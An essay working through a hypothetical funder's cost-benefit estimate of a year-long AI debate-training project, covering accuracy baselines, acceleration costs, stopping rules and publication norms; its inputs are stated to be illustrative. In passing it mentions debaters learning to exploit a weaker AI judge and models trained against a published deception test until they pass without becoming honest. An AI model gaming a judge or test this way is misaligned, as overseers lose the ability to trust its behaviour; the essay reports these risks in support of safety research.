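Suppose four researchers ask the funder to pay for a year's work. They want to train a model by debate so that people without specialist knowledge can judge research claims, such as whether a drug slows a disease or whether a safety test detects deception.

The inputs below are made up, except where a source is named, so a funder could follow the same steps but would need better numbers to get a useful answer.

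### What the funder compares

The team expects non-specialists to judge 70% of claims correctly with the trained debaters, compared with 50% by guessing. But anyone can already set up a debate between two copies of an ordinary model. Carro and colleagues did no debate training, and the people who read their debates judged about 58% of claims correctly. The funder therefore measures the gain from 58%, which makes it 12 points instead of 20.

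Both figures could be wrong. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier work by others, debate training made judges more accurate, but debaters trained against a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit it. The starting point may also be too low. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged factual claims correctly 69.8% of the time after a debate, an accuracy comparable to that of human judges. If ordinary debate works that well on this team's claims, there isn't much left to gain.

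The funder compares safety with acceleration by measuring both in the same unit, a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. One percentage point equals 10,000 of these units.

### From 12 points of accuracy to a safety gain

The funder discounts the 12 points in four steps.

1. Three of them come from debaters that simply know more science, which next year's models will supply anyway. That leaves 9.
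2. Only half of the leading developers would use the method, which leaves 4.5.
3. Developers would use up a third of the gain by taking more risk, which leaves 3.
4. There is a one-in-three chance that somebody else would have provided the same help in time, which leaves 2.

The last discount is easy to forget, but some funders now ask about it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks applicants whether a market failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. For this project the answer is mixed, because product teams want better training signals but have less reason to find out whether outsiders can follow an argument.

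The funder then has to convert the gain in accuracy into a reduction in risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a non-specialist's verdict on one research claim, perhaps that a system is safe to release, will determine whether a catastrophe happens. Each extra percentage point of accuracy would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1% × 1%, or 100 in a million, and a lasting gain of two points would reduce it by 200 in a million.

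### The cost in days

The funder guesses that debate training would improve models as much as 40 days of ordinary progress would, and that others would find the technique 180 days later. With a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in those 180 days, and half the developers using the technique, the head start is 40 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 2 days. Extra investment and faster research add another day.

If a year's delay would lower total existential risk by 1.1 percentage points, a day is worth about 30 chances in a million. So the three days cost 90:

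net effect = 200 − (3 × 30) = 110 chances in a million

The project passes the test, with an estimated benefit of about a 1 in 9,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That would be an excellent result for a year's work by four people, but the inputs to the estimate aren't reliable.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The table changes one input at a time and gives the value beyond which the project does more harm than good.

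| Input | Funder's guess | Project does harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary debate | 58% | above 63% |
| Accuracy with trained debaters | 70% | below 65% |
| Points that better models will supply anyway | 3 | above 8 |
| Share of the gain that developers use up | 33% | above 70% |
| Chance that others provide the same help in time | 33% | above 70% |
| Chance that a catastrophe depends on such a verdict | 1% | below 0.45% |
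| Improvement in the models | 40 days | above 89 days |
| Time until others find the technique | 180 days | above 400 days |
| Value of a year's delay | 1.1 points | above 2.4 points |

The share of developers who use the method isn't in the table because it can't reverse the answer. The same developers produce both the benefit and the harm, so a larger share makes the net effect bigger without changing its sign.

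Changing one input at a time also makes the answer look more robust than it is. If trained debaters got people to 67% and a day were worth 45 instead of 30, the project would do slightly more harm than good (−2), although neither change alone would reverse the answer.

Nobody can measure the chance that a catastrophe depends on such a verdict, and people who have thought hard about the value of delay disagree by more than the table allows for. But the team could measure both accuracy figures within weeks, and a shift of five points in either one would reverse the answer.

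### The team's next best project

A positive net effect only means the project is better than four people doing nothing for a year. The funder should ask what the four would otherwise do.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists alternatives. One concerns consistent mistakes by overseers, like the one the robot hand exploited. Anthropic suggests building test cases in which researchers know the correct reward, so they can see how well a proposed remedy works.

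Suppose the team could build such test cases instead, and that after all discounts this would lower the risk by 150 but also speed up AI by half a day, which would raise the risk by 15. The net reduction would be 135, so choosing the debate project would be a mistake even though it passes the test. To do better than 135, the debate project would have to improve accuracy by at least 13 points over ordinary debate, while it needs only 7 to break even.

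The comparison depends on who else is available. If another group is about to build the same test cases, this team adds little by building them too. The funder should compare the project with other uses of the team's time if money is plentiful and skilled people are scarce, and with other uses of the money if skilled people are plentiful.

### A cheap first experiment

So the choice depends on the gain over ordinary debate, which nobody knows yet. Suppose it is equally likely to be 4, 12 or 20 points, and that acceleration does the same harm in each case.

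| Gain in accuracy | Net effect of the debate project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | −68 | Test cases (135) |
| 12 points | 110 | Test cases (135) |
| 20 points | 288 | Debate (288) |

Without more information, the team should build the test cases and get 135. If a two-month trial revealed the gain first, the team would choose correctly each time and average 186 over a full year. The trial leaves only ten months, which lowers the average to 155, still better than 135. A real trial would sometimes give the wrong result, so the advantage would be smaller.

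Before recruiting anyone, the team could run a check that Elasky and colleagues propose of whether debate is likely to help. It covers the two conditions for success in their experiments, a critic who is better than the judge and a judge who verifies what the critic says. They haven't tested it on subjects like this one, but if the model is no better than the non-specialists at telling sound research claims from unsound ones, the team can stop in the first week.

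The trial could use 1,600 judgements, half after ordinary debates and half after debates between trained copies of an older model. At ten minutes each, that is about 270 hours of participants' time. The team should also record which wrong claims participants approve. As Elasky and colleagues point out, approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

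The funder and the team then write down a rule before anyone sees a result. With the inputs above, the project should continue only if

22 × (gain in accuracy − 3) − 2.25 × (improvement in days) > 135

If the judges gain 17 points and the improvement is 60 days, the project scores 173 and continues. With a 90-day improvement, the same gain scores about 106, so the project stops. If the improvement is 40 days, as expected, the pass mark is a gain of about 13 points. A method with a true gain of 7 points would reach that mark less than 1% of the time, and one with a true gain of 17 would miss it about 4% of the time.

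A team that gets 11 points will think of reasons to continue, such as tired participants or a badly worded question. Some may be good, so the rule could allow one repeat, under conditions also fixed beforehand. The funder can make stopping easier by paying in stages. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, Schmidt Sciences, one of its partners, pays for large projects through one-year awards that depend on progress.

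Schmidt Sciences also warned applicants to its 2026 programme that proposals are uncompetitive if they don't state what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. That is close to requiring a stopping rule. However, none of its six listed selection criteria covers how much a project might speed up AI.

### Choices besides yes and no

The funder can also ask for a different project. The table compares some possibilities, and its first row uses the original guess of 12 points.

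| Choice | Safety gained | Cost of acceleration | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project, published at once | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Redesign for human understanding | 200 | 45 | 155 |
| Narrower domain | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Older models only | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Share with selected groups | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Delay the training method by six months | 160 | 15 | 145 |
| Drop it and build the test cases | 150 | 15 | 135 |

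In the redesign, the critic has to point to evidence that the judge can open, and the team rewards the critic when the judge later answers a related question without help. The gain might fall to 10 points, but only one would come from better-informed debaters, which leaves the same 9 points as before. The signal is less useful for training products, so the acceleration halves. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* encourages work in this direction. It raises the question of when oversight methods constrain what a model learns instead of just improving its performance, and suggests measuring how much better a person and an AI do together.

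The team could narrow the domain to claims about AI safety tests. It would lose the benefit in medicine and other fields but keep most of the benefit for preventing catastrophe, and a model trained on such claims would probably improve less at everything else. Working only on older models is of limited help, because developers can apply a published technique to newer models, while the safety results may not hold for them.

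The differences between most rows are much smaller than the uncertainty about any of them, so it is more useful to check which choices still do well if an estimate is wrong. If a day of acceleration does twice as much harm as the funder thinks, the original project's net effect falls from 110 to 20. The redesign still scores 110, and delaying the training method scores 130.

### Who gets to see the results

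Safety researchers argued at length about publication in 2023, after two papers on new network designs cited interpretability research as an inspiration. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that worries about one of the papers, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, prompted the discussion. According to the case study, neither paper was likely to advance AI by much.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended "differential publishing", which means choosing the audience for each result according to its risk. A risky finding would go first to a few trusted people, and safer ones to a forum, a public preprint or a conference. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, methods for detecting particular behaviour less risky, and further examples of a known finding very safe. They also warned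 that a few results do most of the good and harm, so a team that has published several minor papers without trouble has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Publishing can also undermine any oversight project, because developers can train models against a published test for deception until the models pass it without becoming honest.

The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much to publish. One would publish almost everything. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared freely among its members, kept its findings from everyone else and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda both thought that research too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Their advice is more useful to the funder, who can still choose another project, than to a team that already has a dangerous result.

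Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gave the best account of the drawbacks of secrecy. One quoted the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who argued that tools become good because thousands of people use them, complain and make small repairs. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. At the funder's rate of 30 millionths a day, those tools would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point to justify the six months. That is a large reduction, though not an absurd one to expect from tools that every developer uses.

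James Payor replied that publishing mostly helps people build more powerful systems, and preferred to keep work within groups the researchers trust. When asked how this would work across several organisations, he had no good answer and said he mostly meant a single research group.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If one reader in 100 would notice a particular flaw in the debate method, 300 readers would have a 95% chance of finding it and five readers a 5% chance. Meanwhile, other safety teams may spend months repeating the work or building on something this team knows is wrong.

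Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) describes in unusual detail how to put secrecy into practice. In this context, an infohazard is information that would speed up the development of AGI if it spread.

- Every project is secret, private or public. Named individuals may know about a secret project, named groups about a private one.
- Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and the company normally agrees.
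- A coordinator knows about every secret and private project, and each project keeps a list of who else knows.
- To make a private project public, all its members must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

The policy justifies the short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%. For ten people, it is 60%, so even the "selected groups" in the funder's table should be small. Conjecture also admits that secrecy has a large downside, because most ideas are useful mainly as "brain food" for other people.

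Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets a similar default. New projects at Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming, start at the most private level, and anyone who wants to share one more widely has to justify it. That is sensible for a group that may find dangerous behaviour, but the funder should put a time limit on it. Otherwise a harmless result can stay private because nobody had time to argue for its release.

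Companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. The new approach also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which other safety researchers often need.

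Restrictions may also drive researchers away. Nolan reports that in 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and in 2026 about two. The data firm behind the figures thinks the publication rules may have contributed, though staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere and the company's shift towards products.

The debate project's team could immediately publish its results on human judges, including the failures, and hold back the training method for six months. By then others would probably have found the method, so releasing it would add little acceleration. The table includes a 10% loss of safety because dangerous AI might arrive during the delay, and a similar loss because fewer outsiders would check the work.

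### Signs that someone is bending the test

With this many guesses, a team that wants a particular answer can usually get it. The funder should look out for the following.

- **Only the project's authors made the estimates.** Apollo excludes staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses work whose pay depends on the result. A funder can hold its reviewers to the same rules.
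- **The safety benefit never gets a measure.** A proposal may promise a score for the trained model and only "better oversight" for people. Schmidt Sciences lists benchmarks without a credible argument for their validity among the common reasons that proposals fail.
- **The team counts other people's work on one side only.** Without the fourth discount, for example, the debate project's safety gain would be 300 instead of 200.
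- **The least measurable input changed last.** Raising the chance that a catastrophe depends on a non-specialist's verdict from 0.4% to 1% turns the debate project from harmful to good, and no experiment can show that the change was wrong.
- **No result would make the team stop.** If it would treat both a gain of 4 points and a gain of 20 as grounds for more funding, the trial is only for show.
- **Other teams have already turned the project down.** Conjecture's complaint in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* was that one group can advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement. Suppose five teams consider a harmful project and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%, so the funder should find out why the others declined.
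- **The team withholds whatever is embarrassing.** Keeping a training method private can slow competitors down, but keeping a failed safety test private mostly protects the developer.

Reviewers can also be biased toward rejecting a project. One commenter in the 2023 discussion thought that LessWrong rewards caution about capabilities more than is reasonable. A reviewer who rejects the debate project because it "advances capabilities", without estimating by how much, has skipped the test, just as a team does when it approves its own work.
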